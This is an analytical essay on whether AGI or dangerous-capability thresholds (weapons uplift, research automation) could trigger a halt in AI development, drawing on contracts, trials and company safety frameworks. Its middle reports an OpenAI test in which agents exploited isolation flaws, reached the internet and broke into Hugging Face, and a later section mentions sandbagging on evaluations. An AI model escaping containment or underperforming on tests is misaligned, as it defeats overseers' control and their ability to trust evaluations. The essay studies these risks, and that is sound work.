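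OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the company was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI, which alone had the power to declare AGI, would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

In October 2025 the companies took that power away. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration it made. A good deal depended on the panel's verdict:

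- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.

However, Microsoft's basic rights to models and products now ran through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The companies therefore chose an amount of computation for a limit that had to work before anyone declared AGI.

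Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In late February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

Two months later the companies replaced the remaining conditions with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI published the same terms. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads it the same way, and any other reading seems unlikely.

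Brockman and Huang announced the arrival of AGI about four months later. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) ("In fact, AGI will not arrive the way we imagine") highlights this sequence. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, OpenAI could have made a formal declaration about Astra, and the panel would have had to rule with revenue and research rights at stake. Those terms no longer applied, so Brockman's remark had no such consequence.

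The case gives some support to the third step. Two companies with excellent lawyers and a strong interest in clarity tried a general definition, a profit figure and an expert panel, then settled on dates. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters column in The Daily Star, argues that the condition was neither concrete nor easy to observe. For example, it questions whether anyone could measure a system's performance at most valuable work without deploying it in the real world.

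But there is no sign that OpenAI ever made a formal declaration, so nobody knows how the panel would have ruled or whether the losing side would have accepted the ruling. Whatever the clause's original purpose, by 2025 it mainly determined how money and access to technology were divided, and a date can do that as well as a milestone can. A date would work poorly in a halt agreement, because reaching it wouldn't show whether a system was dangerous. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want new terms, including the freedom to sell its products through other cloud providers. And since the companies never tried a clause based on hazards, the case can't show that one would have lasted longer.

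### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, made in AI Snake Oil, is that a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event", because it would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. They treat the many competing definitions of AGI as a symptom of this, and their argument would apply even if everyone agreed on one.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a milestone because nobody could doubt that an explosion had happened and because the bomb had an immediate effect on the world. They think AGI will have neither property.

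They argue that people would not be able to tell when AGI had arrived, because the ways of defining it all have problems. OpenAI's definition is based on AI's impact on work, which depends partly on what society allows. If people refuse to let AI run large medical experiments on patients, for instance, AI cannot do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is. Other definitions depend on whether a system really understands the world, which researchers cannot easily observe from outside. Benchmark scores are easier to observe, but benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that score well and may not be much use elsewhere.

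Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AGI would have an immediate effect. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computing did, because businesses will have to reorganise around it.

On catastrophic risk, they distinguish capability, a system's ability to solve given tasks, from power, its ability to change the world. Proving an unsolved theorem takes capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments also takes power, which a system has only if people give it the necessary access. They conclude that people can keep even a very capable system under supervision, and that no level of capability makes control infeasible.

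Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception, for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress accelerates. They doubt that this would happen without limit, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems for it. They say definitions of AGI would not provide this warning, because AGI could arrive long before recursive self-improvement or after it. Their reasoning is close to that behind Karnofsky's research tripwire, although they propose only a warning, not a halt.

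Counting them as supporters of dangerous-capability triggers in general would therefore be a mistake. Their distinction between capability and power applies to hazards as well. A model that is good at finding software flaws can do more damage with internet access than without it, so a trigger based only on what the model can do would miss part of what they care about.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to question whether people really decide how much power a system gets. In an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026, which the Huxiu essay recounts, a large number of AI agents exploited flaws in the systems that were supposed to isolate them, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had given the agents that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had built an insecure test environment and should build a better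 one. But an environment that contains a weak system may not contain a strong one, so power depends partly on capability. A system's level of ability therefore matters for safety, though the ability that mattered most here was hacking, which a dangerous-capability trigger could cover.

A threshold can also be useful without marking any sudden change. Nothing special happens to a car at exactly 50 kilometres an hour, but a speed limit still gives drivers and police a common rule. States could likewise set a threshold for general ability below the level at which they expect serious danger. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against AGI as a natural turning point, but their argument is weaker against a threshold that states choose for convenience.

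### The legal case for measurable precursors

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer objects to proposals to ban "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction". She argues that a law has to act before the harm occurs, and that a rule defined by extinction cannot apply until nobody is left to enforce it. She wants to ban the abilities that would make the catastrophe possible, with a precise threshold for each and penalties severe enough to change companies' behaviour.

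She takes nuclear agreements as her model. They refer to 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, nuclear tests with any explosive yield, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity". Inspectors can check such things, and states can keep their conventional weapons.

She also answers a common objection, that courts apply vague definitions all the time. In an ordinary criminal case, she says, society survives a wrong verdict, and the threat of prison keeps most people from doing anything close to illegal. She expects an AGI ban to look more like the EU AI Act, which bans the sale and use of certain systems, leaves companies free to develop them, and mostly punishes violations with fines. Companies would follow the wording of such a ban while defeating its purpose, as multinationals do with tax law, and a ban they had "80%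 avoided" would be useless.

Her objection to defining the ban by its outcome goes a little too far. "Could lead to human extinction" describes a risk, and regulators often judge risks in advance, as when an aviation authority grounds an aircraft before it crashes. In practice, though, developers and officials would disagree about the risk. Miotti's definition of superintelligence has the same problem, because it depends on whether AI could outcompete humanity. The disagreement would be worst when denying the danger was most profitable.

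The nuclear comparison also has problems. The two weights are the International Atomic Energy Agency's rough estimates of how much material a state would need for one bomb, not legal limits. More importantly, inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed way to measure how deceptive an AI system is. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, lists autonomous replication, scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception as examples of precursors. None has a numerical threshold, and the lawyer calls them merely illustrative.

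The closest equivalent in AI to a quantity of plutonium is the computation used in training, which inspectors could estimate from the chips. The lawyer dislikes compute thresholds because she thinks policymakers would choose them for ease of measurement and companies would then find ways around them. She may be right, but then her nuclear examples support measurable conditions in general better than they support her preference for capabilities. Compute thresholds also have a weakness that the plutonium figure lacks, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation.

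A reader who works in Tokyo challenged her more directly, arguing that vague lines can work better than precise ones. In the reader's experience, Japan's tax authority deliberately leaves some lines unclear and punishes companies that follow the letter of the rules but violate their spirit. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but a company that exploits a loophole in bad faith cannot rely on them. The reader argues that an AI authority could enforce a ban on AGI in the same way, and that companies would stay well short of AGI because they could not know exactly where the line was. The reader concedes that such discretion could invite corruption or instability, but thinks the tax authority's professionalism prevents this.

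This reply works well for a national law, where one authority has power over all the companies it judges. It is much weaker for a treaty, because rival states would be unlikely to trust each other's officials, or a shared body, with so much discretion. So the lawyer's case for precise conditions is strongest for an international halt.

### Whether hazards are easier to establish

The fourth step compares general-intelligence triggers with dangerous-capability triggers, but the record of intelligence tests covers only the first kind. The Turing test and ARC-AGI show that people argue about general intelligence, not that they would argue less about weapons uplift or research automation. Showing that would take evidence from cases in which a model approached a hazard threshold and somebody had to decide whether the model had crossed it.

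Tests for dangerous capabilities may cause less dispute than tests for intelligence, because whether a model helps novices complete a laboratory task is a narrower question than whether it is intelligent. But such a trial substitutes harmless tasks for building a weapon, much as Turing substituted conversation for intelligence. A company could accept the trial's results and still deny that they showed any ability to help with a weapon.

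Safety results can also depend on the set-up, as ARC-AGI-3 scores do. Huxiu reports that in August 2026 OpenAI updated the safety documentation for its GPT-Live system after discovering that it had tested a different configuration from the one it released. When it repeated the evaluations, some results changed significantly.

Research automation may need as much defining as AGI does. The Decoder reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" at that point. They preferred this to looking for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. If a halt depended on that milestone, a company that could define it later could decide when the halt began.

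People have argued about intelligence tests when the results could affect sales and reputations but could not stop a company from training its next model. A company would have a much stronger reason to contest a hazard result that triggered a halt. A fair comparison would have to consider both kinds of trigger with similar consequences attached.

Even if hazards proved easier to establish, the final step would still need the premise that the listed hazards include most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. It would also have to rule out alternatives such as named scores, compute thresholds and limits on what AI systems may do. The Economic Observer essayist in Huxiu leans towards the last of these. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time but takes a million actions a day will make 1,000 mistakes a day, and the damage depends on whether it can make payments, delete databases or reach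 critical infrastructure. A reader could accept the essayist's whole account of chess, Go and exams and want stricter limits on agents' access without favouring either kind of halt trigger.

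## How weapons uplift and research automation are defined and tested

A dangerous-capability trigger starts from a threat model, a description of how the harm would come about. People can disagree about the threat model, the threshold, the test and the verdict. On weapons uplift, Anthropic and OpenAI have similar threat models, and most of the disagreement is about what the tests show. On research automation, Anthropic's threshold is now so close to the measured figure that people dispute whether the company has crossed it.

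### The weapons thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the conditions for tracking a danger closely. AI must have a plausible way to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be one that people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

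OpenAI considers biological and chemical weapons to meet these criteria because making one takes expertise that an AI system could supply. It keeps nuclear weapons off its main list, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. A hazard's absence from a list therefore doesn't mean it is unlikely, since it may have been left off because it is hard to measure.

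OpenAI and Anthropic both set a lower threshold for people with little training who want to make a known weapon, and a higher one for the development of new weapons. The table gives OpenAI's wording from the framework and the short wording from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests. CB stands for chemical and biological.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model can do |
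|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with "a basic technical background" | "meaningfully help" that person synthesise a known weapon |
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with basic relevant training | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team that lacks rare specialists | Functionally replace the "rare expert talent" needed for novel weapons |
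| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a weapon without human intervention |

Only the last of these comes with an explicit halt, the same one that OpenAI attaches to critical cyberattack capability.

The companies agree much more closely about this hazard than about AGI, but neither gives a numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that OpenAI's High threshold leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The word "meaningful", which both companies use, is unclear in the same way. The steps a model must help with also vary. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives a fuller version of CB-1, under which the model must help people both obtain a weapon and deploy it. A model that was good at chemistry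 but no use for planning an attack could meet the short version but not the full one.

A company can also reword its threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern" and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

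The change may still have affected Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5. In its June system card for the model, copied in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, although without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That might have been enough for CB-2 under the old wording. Anthropic announced the change publicly, and there is no direct evidence that it had this model in mind. But states would be unlikely to accept a halt trigger that a developer could reword a month before publishing its verdict on a new model.

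Numbers would also be hard to agree on because nobody knows how to turn a threat model into a reliable estimate of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on best practice. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but no such list exists for general-purpose AI systems, which people use in many different settings.

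### Uplift as a ratio

In a trial, researchers can define uplift as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

An uplift of 1 means that AI made no difference, and an uplift of 2 means that it doubled people's success rate.

The uplift ratio doesn't show how often people succeed. A model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 has an uplift of 3, and so does a model that raises it from 20% to 60%. The second model is far more dangerous. A trigger based on uplift would therefore need a minimum success rate as well as a minimum ratio.

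The ratio also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each new model with the models already on the market, each improvement might look small, and its models might never reach the threshold even as novices became steadily more capable.

### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

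For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and told participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the trial's two funders, but neither funder had authority over the design.

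The researchers' main preregistered measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI and five without it did so.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| Three central tasks, as observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
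| Growing cells, as observed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, as estimated later from all five tasks | – | – | 1.42 |

Nine successes are far too few to conclude from an uplift of 0.79 that AI made people slightly worse at the task. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the uplift would have been about 1.2.

Hong and colleagues therefore then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or slightly reduced success, and it probably did not triple the chance of success.

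Suppose a treaty had set its trigger at an uplift of 2. The best estimate is below the trigger, but the interval extends well above it. A developer could cite the estimate to argue against a halt, while a worried government could cite the interval to argue for one. The main comparison could not have settled the matter either, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

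The experts had clearly overestimated how often novices would complete the work. They had also expected AI to more than double the success rate, which the trial neither confirmed nor ruled out. A larger trial could resolve that question, but more test results would not resolve the disagreement between Tyler Cowen and Gary Marcus over what AGI means.

The models were less useful than people had expected, partly because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. They gave good step-by-step help with growing cells, and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a laboratory technique after watching someone do it. During the trial, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without AI became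 more confident that it would have helped.

The final success rates also left out some partial progress. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. If AI mostly helps people past the early obstacles, people given more than eight weeks might benefit more from it.

The trial used mid-2025 models, and models have improved a great deal since. It also provided a working laboratory and split the process into separate tasks, so it can't show whether a novice could do everything alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session. A developer can release several models in that time, so the delay alone is a serious problem for a halt trigger.

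### Why a passed test does not prove danger

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in August 2024, Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the trial, described the basic difficulty. He imagined the head of an AI company trying to find out whether its latest model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon.

A company testing whether a model could help a layperson make a biological weapon might first ask it hard questions about biology. If the model answers well, sceptics can say that knowledge is not enough, because laboratory procedures often fail and have to be adapted. The company could then test whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment. If it can, sceptics can reply that a layperson would not know what to ask or could not carry out the advice. Sceptics could object even to a trial with novices, because the tasks would be easier than making a weapon.

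Righetti concluded that if a model fails such a test it is probably safe, but "if it succeeds, it's still not clear whether it's actually dangerous". This is because each test covers only part of what a weapon-maker would need, and a model would have to help with every essential part to help with the whole.

He also predicted that AI might match experts on every existing test of dangerous capabilities as early as 2025 or 2026, and that many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify a pause. Something like this soon happened with a test of how well people and models troubleshoot virology experiments, published by two non-profits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts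 in direct comparisons.

o3 was also among the models in the trial with novices, where access to AI did not significantly increase success on the central tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. If so, a high score on the virology test would be a much better guide to whether o3 can help a virologist than to whether it can help an untrained terrorist.

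Experts also disagree about how much the existing tests show. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that they do not provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests make the danger plausible. People can therefore agree on a precaution without agreeing that the danger is real. They would find it harder to agree on a halt based on the same evidence, because a halt is far more disruptive.

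Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would convince sceptics. In his "gold standard" trial, non-experts would have three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000 and access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. They would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the manual skills themselves. Half would have access to AI, and the rest would have only the internet.

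This would answer most of the objections to the 2025 trial, which supplied the laboratory and materials. But Righetti accepts that people would still argue about who counts as a non-expert and which virus to use. He also asks whether a success rate of 5% would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. An experiment can't determine that threshold, so states would have to choose one before they saw the results.

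### Why a failed test does not prove safety

Failed tests are reassuring in the way Righetti's argument suggests only if the testers got the model's best performance. A test result is a lower bound on what the model can do at that task, because another team may later get more from it with better prompts, better tools or more time.

OpenAI tries to narrow the gap by testing versions of its models that almost never refuse, at their most capable settings and with the best available tools. It still treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If it plans to release a model's weights, it may also have to retrain the model on dangerous tasks, because an attacker who had the weights could do the same.

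Testers can miss much of what a model can do. A different harness can greatly raise the same model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

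A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes this or, if it can't, to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

Companies can leave a buffer below the threshold, but they need a forecast to choose its size. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for its evaluations to cover a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In its October 2024 review, the company reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on rough ones.

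If a model answers 80% of testers' questions correctly, it can answer at least 80% of them, but for the reasons Righetti gives, this doesn't show whether it can help anyone make a weapon. Testing can therefore understate a model's danger if the testers are unskilful, or overstate it if the questions are too easy.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Under current policies, developers weigh all this evidence themselves. OpenAI chooses in advance which automated test scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Such a score is not conclusive, so an internal group of senior staff considers it along with everything else the group knows, which OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". The group may ask for a closer study, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation.

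According to *Section 2*, notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 also puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on overall risk. According to the same notes, Anthropic had to rely on judgement calls because Mythos Preview had already reached the top of many concrete tests.

Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and it has since treated its strongest models as having crossed it. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

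MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, notes how much the verdict depended on evaluations that people had to run. These evaluations can reflect the real danger better than automated questions do, but they are slower and harder for others to repeat, which would be a problem if a rival state wanted to check the verdict.

These disagreements are about evidence, unlike many of the arguments about AGI. Nobody seems to dispute what a biological weapon is. But the developer still picks the tests, interprets the word "meaningful" and announces the result, so self-interest could affect the outcome at least as much as it does with AGI.

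### What counts as research automation

The threat from research automation is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than people could identify and deal with them, and that people might lose control of the system.

Researchers disagree about how far the loop would go. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, or if computing power for experiments ran short, progress might speed up for a while and then level off. Otherwise, it could keep accelerating.

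OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to put research automation into words, and they have chosen quite different levels.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. The Critical threshold requires either an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist, or a speed-up, sustained for several months, in which the company makes a leap like that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. The same commitment to halt development applies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

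Anthropic's threshold has changed several times. An earlier version applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or that dramatically sped up the scaling of AI. Anthropic later split this into two thresholds, and in February 2026 it adopted a numerical standard instead, under which AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

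Readers soon noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers got twice as much done. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the first. The two can differ greatly, since a researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold increase in the rate of progress and Anthropic's threshold of a twofold increase address much the same danger. A tripling would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. Both thresholds require a sustained increase, which nobody can confirm until it has lasted for some time. OpenAI calls its own measure a "lagging indicator".

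### The figures for research automation

By autumn 2026, Anthropic had published an index of how much of its research Claude leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the figure rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude had come to write more than 90% of the company's new code.

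OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

Independent researchers have been less impressed by AI's ability to do research on its own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are very few, but they show how a system might write nearly all of a company's code and still do research poorly.

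The most thorough study came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access to confidential data, unreleased models and staff. METR published the results on 5 November, and The Indian Express summarises them in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

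Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If Anthropic's threshold referred to researchers' productivity, this estimate would put the model far above it. But the estimate comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system, and people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

The table compares the thresholds and some simpler triggers that a treaty might have used instead.

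| Possible trigger | Evidence by autumn 2026 | Where the evidence comes from | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a company's new code | Over 90% at Anthropic | Self-reported | Yes |
| AI doubles researchers' productivity | About 12 times, at Anthropic | Self-reported by staff to METR | Yes, if the staff are right |
| AI leads a quarter of research work | 26% at Anthropic | Self-reported, with ratings by Anthropic's models | Yes, just |
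| AI leads half of research work | 26% at Anthropic | Self-reported, with ratings by Anthropic's models | No |
| AI can do a research intern's work | OpenAI's announcement | Self-reported | Yes, by OpenAI's definition |
| AI doubles the rate of progress (Anthropic's threshold) | 1.9 times overall, mostly because of AI | METR, using Anthropic's data | Disputed |
| AI answers open research questions to the original authors' satisfaction | Authors rejected both results | Kirgis and colleagues | No |
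| AI multiplies the rate of progress by five (part of OpenAI's Critical threshold) | 1.9 times overall, at Anthropic | METR, using Anthropic's data | No |

The table omits OpenAI's High threshold because the evidence that a model reached it is weak. *2027*, a personal blog post, states that OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, confirms that the model and its system card exist but does not give the rating. If the blog post is right, this threshold was also reached in autumn 2026.

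Most of these triggers are reasonable ways to express the same worry, and about half of them would already have fired. Research automation therefore has much the same definition problem as AGI. The difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI have written their definitions down, and a treaty could do the same.

### The dispute over Anthropic's twofold threshold

The 1.9-times increase METR measured is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but the two use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to progress from 2018 to 2024. The increase by Anthropic's standard would be larger than 1.9 times if progress was slower from 2018 to 2024 than in METR's baseline period, and smaller if it was faster.

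The threshold also counts only acceleration caused by AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* ("Anthropic nearly doubles the pace at which it develops its models") reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this share very uncertain. At that share, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also gave a wider range for the overall increase, from 1.3 to 3 times, to allow for other uncertainties. Applying the same 80% share to that range gives about 1.2 to 2.6 times for AI alone, which includes Anthropic's threshold of 2.

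METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to Diario Popular, METR cautioned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. So the best available test of this supposedly specific hazard relies on a measure of general ability. OpenAI has since gone further by suggesting that shared thresholds be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls "our closest approximation of model IQ".

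People who have examined the evidence disagree. In July, before METR's study began, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. By November Anthropic was less sure, and warned in the amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #193*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a finding that Anthropic will soon meet that definition.

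In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. He also highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further. He calculates that if the trend simply continues, it will lead to full recursive self-improvement (RSI) within a year, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

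Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

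This argument is narrower than the one about AGI. Cotra and Anthropic are discussing the same quantity and may differ by only a few tenths, so more months of data could lead them to agree. But the measurements may become less reliable as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from later in November, that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

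Outsiders also can't check the calculation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That second concern is reasonable, because helping more developers speed up AI research could make it less safe. But an inspector enforcing a halt would need to see that evidence, and so would any rival state expected to halt as well.

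## What happened when dangerous-capability thresholds were reached

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several times that one of their models had reached a dangerous-capability threshold, or that they could no longer rule it out. Each time, the company strengthened its safeguards. Only one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, appears to have reached a threshold at which its developer had explicitly committed to halt development. OpenAI paused part of its work for several weeks and then released the model.

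### Precautionary designations

Anthropic made the first of these announcements in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It added filters against weapons-related requests and made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic said at the time that it had not established that the model was this capable, but could no longer clearly rule it out. This was a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as over a threshold without having shown that it is.

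OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, and in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It had no definitive evidence that either model had reached its High threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still describes GPT-5.3-Codex only as a model the company "treated as" High.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding | What the developer did |
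|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for weapons | Could not rule it out | Added protections and released the model |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, for biology and chemistry | Could not rule it out | Added safeguards and released the model |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, for cyberattacks | Could not rule it out | Added safeguards and released the model |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, for cyberattacks | Could not rule it out | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
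| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, for cyberattacks | Model had reached it | Restricted its most advanced cyber features and began the release on 3 September |

These designations give some support to the claim that people can agree on hazards more easily than on general intelligence. A company can make such a designation before experts agree on whether the danger is real.

But the designations also show how hard it is to establish a hazard. In four of the five cases, the developer could not say whether the model had crossed the threshold. The burden of proof made agreement easier, and a generality trigger could use the same one. A treaty could require a halt once nobody can rule out that a system matches people across most cognitive tasks. Such a trigger would probably have fired by now, since some serious researchers already believe that AGI has arrived.

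The first three designations also required little of the companies. They had to add some filters, do some security work and inconvenience some customers, but they could still release the models. A company facing a halt might decide that it could rule out the danger after all, because no test score determines when a developer can do so.

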